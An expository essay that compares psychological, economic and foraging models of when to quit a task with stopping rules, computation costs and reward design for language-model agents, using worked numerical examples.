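# What counts as effort cost and opportunity cost for a language-model agent

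## How models of human quitting weigh effort, alternatives and past investment

Quitting is the decision to leave a task that one could continue. Psychologists, economists and ecologists have built models of it for people and other animals. Most weigh the likely benefit of further work against its costs, but the models differ in which costs they include. The same decision now comes up for language-model agents. These are AI systems in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a code editor or a search engine and reading the results. Suppose such an agent is repairing a program and has failed the same test 30 times, editing the code after each failure. What could make stopping the better choice?

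A human programmer might stop debugging because she is tired, because a colleague needs her for something else, or because she has concluded that the fault lies in code she cannot change. The last would be just as good a reason for an agent to stop. The first two are harder to apply to an agent, since it is unclear what tiredness would be in a language model, and an agent usually has no other work to turn to.

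A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and its provider charges for them. When the model runs as an agent, software called a harness runs its tool calls, keeps its history and sets its limits. In each turn the model writes an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history, and the model rereads the history before its next action. A failed attempt therefore costs money even if nothing in the model gets tired. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 58,000 tokens of history at the thirtieth turn and about 870,000 over all thirty turns, though providers often charge less for text the model has processed before. When the history outgrows the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once, the harness has to drop or summarise something. The run ends when the model writes a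 final answer or reaches a budget, a limit set by the user or the harness on tokens, turns, tool calls, money or time.

The model's instructions and training determine whether it writes that final answer after 3 failures or after 300. Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people. They then commonly train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a check gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can lower the scores of long attempts by subtracting a step penalty for each turn, tool call or token. When people later use the agent, there is usually no reward, and the model acts on the tendencies it acquired in training.

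### A rule that the models share

Models of human quitting roughly share one rule, which is to continue while the expected gain from the next unit of work exceeds its effort cost plus the value of the best alternative. Effort cost is whatever makes further work on a task less attractive in itself. The value of the best alternative, called the opportunity cost, is what the same time, attention or money would bring if used for that alternative instead. An agent's alternatives make up its outside option. They might include reporting failure, asking the user for help or starting another task, and each has some value.

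Suppose the agent with the failing test can fix nine out of ten bugs of this kind, each attempt at a fixable bug succeeds one time in ten, and a repair is worth $10 to the user. The first attempt has a 9% chance of success, so it is worth 90 cents. Each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't fix this bug. After 30 failures, the probability that it can has dropped from 90% to about 28%, and the next attempt is worth about 28 cents. If an attempt costs 20 cents in tokens, the 31st is still worth making, and the agent should give up only after 35 failures. Now suppose the agent could earn 15 cents after costs by putting the same work into another job. An attempt at the bug must then be worth at least 35 cents, so the agent should have switched after 27 failures.

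This sum includes the evidence about the bug from the 30 attempts, but not the money spent on them. That money is a sunk cost, a past investment that nobody can recover whatever the agent does now.

The rule covers only the next unit of work, which is enough here because each failure makes the next attempt less promising. When several units of work are needed to produce any result, as in a long proof, the whole stretch has to count as one unit. The dollars in the example are the user's, so although the rule identifies when stopping would be better by some measure of gain and cost, it doesn't establish whether anything in the agent tracks that measure. Each of the human models also includes a hypothesis about what the cost consists of and how it changes what a person does.

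### Effort as a reading of what else one could do

Mental work can become unpleasant, and people who keep at it often get worse at it. One explanation is that the work drains a physical resource. *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) instead proposes that the cause is competition between tasks for limited mental processes. Some of these can serve only a few tasks at once, especially executive function, the processes that keep a goal in mind, switch between tasks and hold back habitual responses. Using them for one task means not using them for the next-best one, so their use has an opportunity cost even if it consumes nothing.

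On this theory, other parts of the mind continuously estimate these costs and benefits, and the person experiences the estimate as a feeling of effort. *When do we experience effort?*, a later paper that rejects accounts of this type, quotes the theory's description of felt effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing. The feeling leads the person to shift some of the machinery away from the current task, and performance drops.

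A person in this model quits because something else has come to look better. If that is right, higher pay should revive somebody who seems exhausted, and a phone on the desk should make the same arithmetic feel harder. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, the model also implies that the balance of cost and reward steadily worsens during a long task with a fixed reward, so the person withdraws effort. The study says that, in this theory, people with little else to do still have daydreaming as an alternative, which is immediately rewarding and always available. A hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so its opportunity cost is higher at each moment.

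*The intrinsic cost of cognitive control* (2013), one of the commentaries printed with the article, makes what has become the main objection. Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick welcomed the move from dwindling resources to value, but found the emphasis on opportunity costs problematic. They preferred the simpler view that exerting mental control is costly in itself.

The two accounts differ most in what they predict for a person who has nothing else to do. If effort is a cost in its own right, hard thinking should stay unpleasant, whereas if effort measures forgone alternatives, the unpleasantness should fade once the alternatives are gone. The opportunity-cost model can explain lasting unpleasantness by counting daydreaming as an alternative that is always available, so the cost never falls to zero. But this makes the model harder to test, because an alternative that is always present, and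 that hard tasks always crowd out, leads to much the same predictions as an intrinsic cost. The explanation also assumes that an idle mind finds something rewarding to do.

### Effort as a cost in itself

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put the intrinsic cost into a formula. Their theory concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that responds when a task demands control, though one can follow the calculation without the anatomy. The brain has to choose a control signal. A signal has an identity, which is the task it serves, and an intensity, which is how strongly it overrides whatever the person would do by default. Its expected value in the present state is:

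EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

To value a signal, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability under that signal, adds up the products, and subtracts a cost that grows with the signal's intensity. The value of an outcome is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the best signal available after that outcome. A failed attempt can therefore have value if it leaves the person better placed for the next one, for example by ruling out one possible location of a fault.

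Suppose that a correct answer pays $10, and that light, moderate and intense concentration make a correct answer 50%, 80% and 90% likely, at an effort cost equivalent to $1, $3 and $6. The expected values are then $4, $5 and $3, so moderate concentration is best. If the pay falls to $4, light concentration is best, with a value of $1 against 20 cents for moderate. If it falls to $1, even light concentration has a value of minus 50 cents. The person then does best to exert no control, which in practice means giving up or answering out of habit.

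In Shenhav and colleagues' theory, quitting is a change of signal. The brain keeps its chosen signal until monitoring detects a change in the situation that makes another signal better. Diminishing payoffs from the current task are one of the changes they list. A person might therefore stop because success has become less likely, the reward has shrunk, the task now demands more concentration, or something better has appeared.

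The formula also shows how the theory differs from the opportunity-cost model. Its cost term depends only on the signal. The brain accounts for alternatives separately, when it compares the values of different signals and picks the highest. The common rule likewise treats effort cost and the value of the best alternative as separate amounts, and adds them. On the account of Kurzban and Myers, adding them would be at least partly a mistake, because felt effort is already largely an estimate of what the alternatives are worth, so the sum would count the same loss twice.

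A model needs a separate cost term for effort only if people avoid demanding work when nothing else is at stake. Psychologists had long believed this about physical work. In 1943 Clark Hull stated as a law that when two courses of action bring the same reward, an organism gradually learns to take the less laborious one. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues noted that people had often assumed the same of mental work without testing it directly, and devised a test with cards.

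In their first experiment, 43 participants drew 500 times from either of two decks on a screen. Each card showed a digit. If the digit was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five; if it was purple, whether it was even. The experimenters did not mention that the decks differed in how often the colour changed. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so participants could mostly keep applying the same rule. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time, so they usually had to switch rules. Participants drew from the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 (84%) favoured it overall.

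Kool and colleagues addressed the obvious alternative explanations for that result. Participants were unlikely to be choosing the easier deck to finish sooner, because the experimenters had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did. Avoiding mistakes doesn't seem to explain the preference either, since the 14 participants who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck chose it even more often, on 80% of trials. Participants also don't seem to have been guessing what the experimenters hoped to see, because the 12 who said that they had noticed no difference in switching between the decks still chose the easier one 71% of the time. The explanation by saved time matters most for a comparison with agents, because extra thinking by a language model directly adds tokens and seconds, whereas the aversion found in people is at least partly independent of time.

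Avoidance shows that effort has a cost but gives little indication of its size. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured that cost in money. Participants did the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. The 1-back is easy, and the task gets harder as N increases. After practising every level, participants chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less. The experimenters raised the 1-back offer when a participant refused it and lowered it when a participant accepted, in ever smaller steps, until the two options were about equally attractive.

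For 25 younger adults (average age 22), $2.00 for the 4-back was worth the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. For 25 older adults (average age 75), the equivalent was $0.40, so they would give up $1.60. Each level took the same time, and the experimenters paid for sustained effort regardless of score. People made more mistakes at the harder levels, but offers for those levels were still worth less to them after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and speed.

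Participants varied widely around the average price, with some taking the easier level at every choice and others always taking the harder one. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports similar variation. Most people strongly prefer the easy task, but some choose the difficult one now and then, especially as the prospect of reward grows. People usually dislike effort, then, but the strength of that dislike should be measured for each person.

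These results don't show whether the cost of effort is intrinsic or an opportunity cost. Someone who holds the opportunity-cost view can accept every figure and still argue that frequent switching, or a 4-back task, leaves less of the mind free to wander. But the experiments do provide a method that doesn't rely on reports of feelings. Researchers offer a choice between easy and hard work, keep time and success as equal as possible, and measure how much reward it takes to reverse the preference.

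### Leaving when the rate of gain falls

Ecologists have studied quitting in foraging animals. An animal feeding in a patch, such as a bush full of caterpillars, finds less and less food as it eats, and eventually does better to look for a new patch. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate across the whole environment, including the time spent travelling between patches.

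Let G(t) be the total gain after t minutes in a patch and T the travel time to the next one. An animal that stays t minutes in every patch gains G(t) every T + t minutes, so its average rate is G(t)/(T + t). Another minute in the patch raises this average while the current rate of gain is above it, and lowers it once the current rate has fallen below. The average is therefore highest if the animal leaves when the two rates are equal.

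If a patch yields 10(1 − e^(−t/5)) units of food after t minutes, it holds 10 units in all, and the current rate starts at 2 units a minute and falls as 2e^(−t/5). Setting this equal to the average rate, with T minutes of travel included, gives e^(t/5) = 1 + (T + t)/5. The solution is a stay of about 5.7 minutes when travel takes 5 minutes, and about 9.7 minutes when it takes 20.

| Minutes in the patch | Gain so far | Current rate | Average rate, 5 minutes' travel | Average rate, 20 minutes' travel |
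|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 5.7 | 6.8 | 0.64 | **0.64** | 0.26 |
| 9.7 | 8.6 | 0.29 | 0.58 | **0.29** |
| 15 | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The patch is the same in both cases, and only the distance to the next one differs. The animal should leave about 3.2 units of food behind when the next patch is near and 1.4 when it is far. The theorem doesn't include fatigue or a dislike of effort. Its only cost is time that the animal could have spent elsewhere, so it is a pure opportunity-cost model. Under this model, an animal with nowhere else to go has no reason to leave before the gains run out.

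The prediction about travel time holds up fairly well. Wolfe's *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time* reports that the theorem describes people's behavior in basic laboratory foraging tasks, where they stay longer in a patch when the next one takes longer to reach. Stone's *Knowing when to quit* collects examples from other animals. Richard Cowie found in 1977 that the theorem predicted when great tits would leave a patch. Male dung flies, which gain less from each additional minute with the same female, mate for 36 minutes on average, while the theorem predicts 41.

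Ladybird larvae, which extract food from an aphid more slowly the longer they feed on it, are a weaker case. They fed for longer when aphids were scarce, but their feeding times matched the predictions poorly. Stone suggests that this may be because the average rate has no sharp peak, so leaving somewhat early or late reduces it only slightly. The worked example has the same property. With 5 minutes of travel, an animal that stays 9.7 minutes instead of the ideal 5.7 overstays by 70% but loses only about 8% of its average rate. Moderate timing errors are therefore poor evidence that an animal is failing to weigh gains against alternatives. Whether its stays lengthen and shorten with travel time is better evidence.

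The loads that honeybees carry back to the hive match the theorem's prediction if one assumes that bees maximise energy gained per unit of energy used. A model in which they maximise pollen collected per minute fits very badly. The theorem works for any resource, so anyone applying it has to find out which one the forager economises on. An agent uses time, tokens, money and space in its context window all at once, and the best moment to stop can differ for each.

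The theorem also assumes that the animal knows the average rate for its environment. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, asked what an ideal forager should do if it has to learn from experience what kind of patch it is in. In their simplest version, there are two kinds of patch, and neither runs down. Suppose that rich patches yield two finds a minute on average and poor ones yield one. The forager keeps a score, the logarithm of the odds that its patch is rich. Each find adds 0.69 to the score and each minute subtracts 1, so the score tends to rise in a rich patch and fall in a poor one, though it fluctuates a good deal by chance. The forager leaves when the score falls to a set threshold.

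Kilpatrick and colleagues found that when patches do run down, the ideal forager usually follows Charnov's rule. Under heavy uncertainty it departs from the rule systematically, staying too long in poor patches and leaving rich ones too soon. It still makes the best use of what it has seen, but it can't tell the patches apart soon enough. The agent with the failing test is in a similar position. Thirty failures on a hopeless bug look wasteful to anyone who knows the bug is hopeless, but the agent had to learn that from the failures. Fruitless persistence means continuing when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost. Before applying that label to a run, an observer has to consider what the agent could have known at each turn.

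### Past investment

In all the models so far, past investment affects whether a person continues only as evidence about their prospects. But people are also more likely to continue with something if they have already put money, time or effort into it, even when their prospects are the same. This is the sunk cost effect, and the standard demonstrations come from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985).

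In one of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, students imagined that they were running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, another firm starts selling a radar-invisible plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the funds to finish its plane, 41 of 48 students said yes. Other students read a version in which the company had spent nothing and the rival plane was already on sale when an employee proposed using the last $1 million of the research budget to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 said yes. A $1 million plane may have sounded shoddier than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer changed the figure in the second version to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

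The students were spending imaginary money, but the experimenters also ran a test with real money at a university theatre. They randomly charged people buying season tickets the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups, although everyone had tickets to the same plays. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had only 17 to 19 people, and the bigger discount had no more effect than the smaller one, so the study is better evidence that past payment affects persistence than of how large the effect is. The encyclopedia entry *sunk cost fallacy* cites work from 2018 in which mice, rats and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward.

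In the common rule, past investment might add its own weight in favour of continuing, or it might change how good the prospects look. There is some evidence for the second. Arkes and Blumer gave the story of the plane to new groups of students and asked them to rate the project's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Students who read that the company had already invested gave an average of 41, and those who read that it had not gave 34. The experiment could not show whether the higher estimate led people to continue or whether they arrived at it to fit a decision they had already made. Tests of the effect in language-model agents have the same problem, and a further one, because an agent's history records what it has spent and what it has learned in the same text.

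## The view that computation is the agent's effort cost

A language model doesn't tire, but everything an agent does uses computation, which resembles effort in several ways that matter when deciding whether to quit. Computation is scarce, because context windows and budgets are finite. It is easy to measure, because the harness can count every token, whereas Westbrook and colleagues needed a series of pay offers to estimate the effort cost of one memory task for a person. Providers also publish its price. On this view, tokens, turns and time are the agent's effort, and a sensible agent uses them only while they improve the result.

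Token counts also track what people find demanding. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the length of this working predicts how long people take on the same problems. This holds across four domains of reasoning, both between items within a task and between tasks. Length is therefore a reasonable measure of how much work a problem requires, but it doesn't show whether a model is averse to that work. Kool and colleagues' participants showed such an aversion when they avoided the harder deck of cards even though the easier one saved them no time.

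### The value of computation

In the 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in a later decision minus the cost of computing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

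Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the idea on the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the gain came from choosing which positions to examine.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, gave the theory a general form. An agent chooses among several options, can run computations to learn what each is worth, and pays c for every computation. The value of a policy for computing and stopping is:

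Value = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − cN ]

Here N is the number of computations the agent runs before stopping, and μᵢ is what it then expects option i to be worth.

Suppose an agent can submit either a workaround worth $6.50 to the user or a full repair, which is worth $10 if two assumptions about the code both hold and nothing otherwise. Each assumption independently has a 60% chance of holding, and checking one costs 40 cents. Without any checks, the repair is worth $3.60 on average, so the workaround is better. One check alone can't change that, because even if it succeeds, the repair is worth only $6 on average. But there is a 36% chance that both assumptions hold, and the repair is then worth $3.50 more than the workaround, so the average gain from checking is $1.26. The checks cost 64 cents on average, since the second is needed only if the first succeeds. Starting to check is therefore worth 62 cents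 on average.

An agent that looked only one check ahead would have submitted the workaround at once. Hay and colleagues proved that a one-step rule can err only by stopping too early, because whenever it recommends another computation, so does the best policy. They also proved that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example, this limit is $1.26 divided by 40 cents, or about three checks. Halving the price of a check would double it.

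### Sampling until an answer is good enough

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a related problem, usually told as a story about Pandora. She has closed boxes containing prizes of unknown size, pays to open each one, and keeps the best prize she finds. Every box has a reservation price, which *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) explains as the value of an outside option at which opening the box would gain her exactly nothing. She should open the boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

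Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied this to a common way of improving a model's output, which is to sample several answers to the same prompt, score them with a second model, and keep the best. Each sample is a box, and since all of them come from the same model and prompt, they share one cost c and one distribution of scores. If the best score so far is v, another sample X improves on it by max(X − v, 0), which is zero when the new answer is worse. The average improvement shrinks as v rises, so there is a threshold τ at which it just covers the cost:

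E[ max(X − τ, 0) ] = c

Sampling should stop once the best score reaches τ. Looking one step ahead is enough here, unlike in the example of the two checks. The distribution of scores stays the same and the best score can only rise, so once another sample isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation gives τ = 1 − √(2c). Suppose a perfect answer is worth $10 and a sample costs 20 cents, so c is 0.02. The threshold is then 0.8, and reaching it takes five samples on average. At 80 cents a sample, the threshold falls to 0.6, which takes 2.5 samples on average to reach. The rule doesn't depend on the total already spent, so an agent that followed it could not commit the sunk cost fallacy.

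In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, so Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from the samples so far. It sets the threshold on the high side to avoid stopping early on too little evidence. They tested it on 200 prompts with four models of seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). For the more demanding quality targets, it matched the quality of taking a fixed number of samples per prompt while using 15–35% fewer samples. In that test the user set the target quality directly instead of a cost per sample, so the saving shows the benefit of adapting to each prompt more than the benefit of assigning computation a cost. When the experimenters set a cost per sample, the algorithm came close to the best fixed number of samples or beat it, without knowing that number beforehand.

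### Abstaining when success looks unlikely

Independent samples don't represent a long attempt well, because each step in such an attempt builds on the last. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derived a rule for abandoning a single answer partway through. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed payoff r, which represents the value of the alternative, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

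Suppose the model abstains at the current token with probability p, and let C be the expected reward if it continues. Its expected reward is:

p × r + (1 − p) × C

This is linear in p, so the best p is either 0 or 1, and the model should abstain exactly when C is below r. But C depends on the rule itself, because a model that continues now may still abstain later. Davidov and colleagues therefore replaced C with V, the probability that the model will answer correctly if it never abstains, so that the model abstains as soon as V falls below r. They proved that, given the true V, this rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining.

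To estimate V, they trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations at each token and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each baseline method had only one point at which the model could abstain, either before the first token or after 100 tokens. The decision came from a similar probe, from asking the model whether it could answer correctly, or from fine-tuning the model to abstain. The table gives the share of submitted answers that were correct when each method abstained on 90% of problems.

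| Model | Never abstaining | Best baseline before the first token | Best baseline after 100 tokens | Davidov and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The rule is clearly better at picking which tenth of the problems to answer, but answering so few means that Phi-3-mini solves 6.4% of all the problems instead of 16%, and Qwen 9.1% instead of 43%. Abstaining this often beats always answering only if r is above about 0.11 for Phi-3-mini and 0.38 for Qwen.

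The rule saves tokens because, on average, it abandons an answer before the halfway point. But the formula doesn't penalize token use. If using tokens really had no downside, a model with accurate estimates would do at least as well by finishing every answer before deciding whether to submit it. The value of the outside option, r, triggers the stop. So as a model of quitting, Davidov and colleagues' rule is more about alternatives than effort.

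*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the missing cost. Under its rule, the agent compares, at each step, the cost of passing the task to a stronger model with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost from there on. Suppose a wrong answer costs $10. Asking for help costs $2 and leaves a 5% chance of error, so its expected cost is $2.50. The agent is 70% sure of its answer, so submitting it now has an expected cost of $3. If a 20-cent check would settle whether the answer is right, checking first and asking for help only if it is wrong costs 95 cents on average. If the check costs $2, that average rises to $2.75, and the agent should ask for help straight away.

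### Four costs in one run

The formulas that include a cost for computation treat it as a single amount, but an agent's run has at least four costs: the tokens the model generates, the context it uses up, money and elapsed time. An hour of waiting uses no context, but used context becomes available again only if the harness discards or summarises part of the history.

*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes a run that shows how far token counts, dollar cost and elapsed time can diverge as measures of computation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proofs, for a program to check, of problems from a university mathematics competition. It used about 1.9 billion tokens, at an estimated cost of $1,760. The text it generated made up 0.9% of the tokens but 23.1% of the cost, while rereading stored history made up 95.4% of the tokens and 51.4% of the cost. The run lasted 51.6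 hours, but the model worked for only 17.7 of them and spent the rest waiting for the provider's rate limits to lift or for the user to come back.

Rereading also makes later turns cost more than earlier ones. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of its 40 turns adds 500 tokens written by the model and 4,500 returned by tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written, and $0.20 per million reread from the cache, where the provider stores earlier text. Storing new text costs 25% more than reading it normally, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

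| Turn | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $0.18 | $0.22 |
| 2 | 25,000 | $0.22 | $0.07 |
| 20 | 115,000 | $0.94 | $0.09 |
| 40 | 215,000 | $1.74 | $0.11 |
| All 40 | 4,700,000 | $38.40 | $3.85 |

Without caching, turn 40 costs nearly ten times as much as turn 1, although the agent does the same amount of new work in both. *The Harness Effect* (2026) notes that total reading grows with the square of the number of turns, so an 80-turn run would involve 3.7 times as much reading as a 40-turn run. With caching, turn 40 costs about 1.5 times as much as turn 2. The provider's caching discount therefore largely determines how steeply the cost of persisting rises. *TraceLab* (2026) found that rereading made up 59.5% of the cost of real coding sessions when cached text cost about a tenth of the normal price. At that discount, rereading would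 be 55% of the bill for the 40-turn run, and at Fable 5.2's prices it is 23%.

When rereading is cheap, the cost of a turn depends mostly on what the agent adds to its history. In the example, opening a 25,000-token document would add 25 cents to any turn, more than twice what an ordinary turn 40 costs in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same pattern when it broke down the cost of one coding run.

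Reducing one of the four costs can raise another. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools increased the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. A delay can also cost money. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if a slow test delays turn 40 by ten minutes, the model has to process the whole history again, and the turn costs $2.17 instead of $0.11.

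Anthropic's fast mode lets users buy time, running up to 2.5 times faster at double the price. But a deadline works differently from a price. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) shows that Weitzman's rule can do arbitrarily badly when boxes expire, because following it may mean opening a slightly more attractive box first and losing one that was about to expire.

### Who pays and who decides

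The main objection to treating computation as the agent's effort cost is that the operator, the person or company running the agent, pays for it, and the agent doesn't. If the operator switches the 40-turn run to fast mode, the price doubles, but unless someone tells the model, its input stays the same and it can't respond to the change. With human effort, the person who decides whether to continue also feels the effort. Even an agent that knows its prices could be like an employee who sees the charges on a company credit card but doesn't mind them.

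The objection is weaker when applied to context. An agent that fills its context window may lose information it needs, which harms its work whoever pays. A hard budget has a similar effect. Even if tokens are free, it gives each one a shadow price, which is how much one more token would improve the best achievable result. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built on roughly this principle. The controller ranks searching, splitting up the question and answering by their estimated value per unit of budget, and penalises the first two when the budget is tight.

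Defenders of the view can also reply that a stopping rule can be right for an agent to follow no matter who pays for the computation. A lawyer who bills by the hour should stop researching when another hour would help her client less than it costs him, even though she would profit from continuing. An agent that works for a user has the same reason to count the user's costs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard of this kind, which an agent meets if its program is the best one that its hardware could run in its environment. Wasted computation counts against a program because it leads to worse results, whether or not the program finds computing unpleasant.

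The reply succeeds as a claim about how an agent should stop. To follow such a rule, the agent or its harness needs the prices, the value of success and a rough estimate of the remaining work. It also needs to be told whose costs to count, since the company paying for the tokens and the customer waiting may prefer different stopping points. But the reply gives no reason to expect that an agent left to itself will stop there. Supporting a model that predicts when agents stop requires evidence that their behaviour changes when only the cost changes, which is how Kool, Westbrook and their colleagues tested people.

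Most systems that use these stopping rules can't provide that evidence, because the language model doesn't make the decisions. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm chooses when to stop sampling, and Fang and colleagues' controller selects each action. *STARE* (2026) adds a learned stopping rule to agents that answer questions about long videos, without changing their prompts, tools or weights, so each agent behaves as it otherwise would until the rule halts it. In Davidov and colleagues' tests, asking the models whether they could answer correctly often worked no better than never abstaining, while the probe that read their activations did far better. The activations therefore held useful information about the models' prospects that the models didn't use well when asked.

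Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models come to use computation rationally without any reward for saving it. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen3 models puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested pairs one at a time when there were few variables, but tended to use each observation to rule out many pairs at once when there were more. However, the second method may also be more likely to give the right answer on large puzzles, and the models could have learned it from people's written solutions. The experiment never varied the cost of computing, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

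Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, varied the cost and let the model decide. In one task, one of three boxes held a prize. Qwen3-8B could guess which, or check a box first, which reduced the prize by a known factor. It followed the best policy in 23% of 100 puzzles when it didn't know how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when the prompt gave the probabilities. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because nobody can work out the best policy without the probabilities. Still, the result shows that even a small model can weigh the cost of checking against the chance of guessing right when the prompt gives those probabilities.

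In a more realistic task, the model had to write code to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could run its code straight away or test its guesses first, and each test and each run reduced the reward. Ding and colleagues trained the model on that reduced reward, which works much like a step penalty. The trained model still tested first in every case, whether a run reduced the reward by more or less than a test did. Its choice between testing and running depended on the relative size of these reductions only when the prompt included estimates of the likely format.

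## The view that only training can make effort costly

An agent that doesn't pay for its own computation needs some other reason to use less of it, and on one view only training can supply that reason. People get tired without being taught to, but a language model carries nothing from one turn to the next except the history. At turn 30 it has the same weights as at turn 1 and a longer text to read, so if it is more inclined to stop, training must have made it respond that way to such histories.

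Training that scores only the final answer gives the model no reason to do so, because a repair after 300 turns earns as much as a repair after 3. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out what this means for agents that use tools to examine images. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a tool call is worth:

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call)

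On this view, an agent has an effort cost only if extra steps lowered its score during training. If the reward has no cost term, a tool call that raises the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point is still worth making. Srinivasan argues in *Learning When to Use Tools* that agents with such a reward tend to call tools more often than they need to.

### When giving up earns more reward

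Consider an agent that gets a reward of V for success and r for quitting, loses λ for every turn, and has the same chance h of succeeding on each turn. If it takes one more turn and then quits, it expects hV + (1 − h)r − λ. That is more than r when:

h(V − r) > λ

The condition is the same for an agent that plans never to quit. It needs 1/h turns on average, so it expects V − λ/h, which is greater than r exactly when h(V − r) exceeds λ.

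If the reward for success is V = 1, the reward for admitting failure is r = 0, and the penalty per turn is λ = 0.01, the agent should quit when its chance of success is below 1% per turn. If λ and r are both 0, it should never quit, because any chance of success is worth more than a reward of zero. Rewarding the agent for admitting failure doesn't change this by itself, because as long as success earns more than quitting, the agent can take another turn without penalty and still collect r later.

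If h never changed, the agent would quit immediately or not at all. With the failing test, though, each failure lowered h. If a repair earns a reward of 1, the price of 20 cents per attempt becomes a penalty of 0.02, and the agent should again quit after 35 failures. With a penalty of 0.01 it should quit after 42, and with no penalty it should never quit.

The formula gives the behaviour with the highest average reward, but training may not reach it. If a model never gives up during training, training can't reinforce giving up, even when that would have scored better. A tendency to stop that suited the training tasks may also work badly on later tasks, which may be much longer or harder.

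### Discounting and hard limits

Reinforcement learning has two other common ways of taking time into account, and people can easily mistake either for a step penalty. The first is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each turn before it arrives. If γ is 0.99, a success worth 1 is worth 0.90 after 10 turns and 0.74 after 30, so the agent should prefer the faster of two equally reliable methods. But a late success is still worth something, so if quitting pays nothing, the agent should keep trying. With discounting in place of a step penalty, another turn is better than quitting when:

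h(V − r) > r(1 − γ)/γ

The right-hand side functions as λ and is zero when r is zero. Even if the reward for quitting is 0.2, the agent should continue until its chance of success falls to about 0.25% per turn.

A hard limit on turns or tokens doesn't penalize the agent until the agent reaches it. An agent with a 1% chance of success per turn and 50 turns left has a 39% chance of succeeding if it uses them all. It scores zero whether it gives up now or runs out of turns. If reporting failure earns points, the agent should still wait until its last turn to do so. A limit gives each turn a shadow price, which can change which method the agent should choose, but it doesn't make unused turns worth anything.

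Some developers also leave runs that hit the limit out of training, so running out doesn't count as a failure. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent, cites mixed results from this practice, including one study in which outputs grew too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small trials and kept the overlong runs in training.

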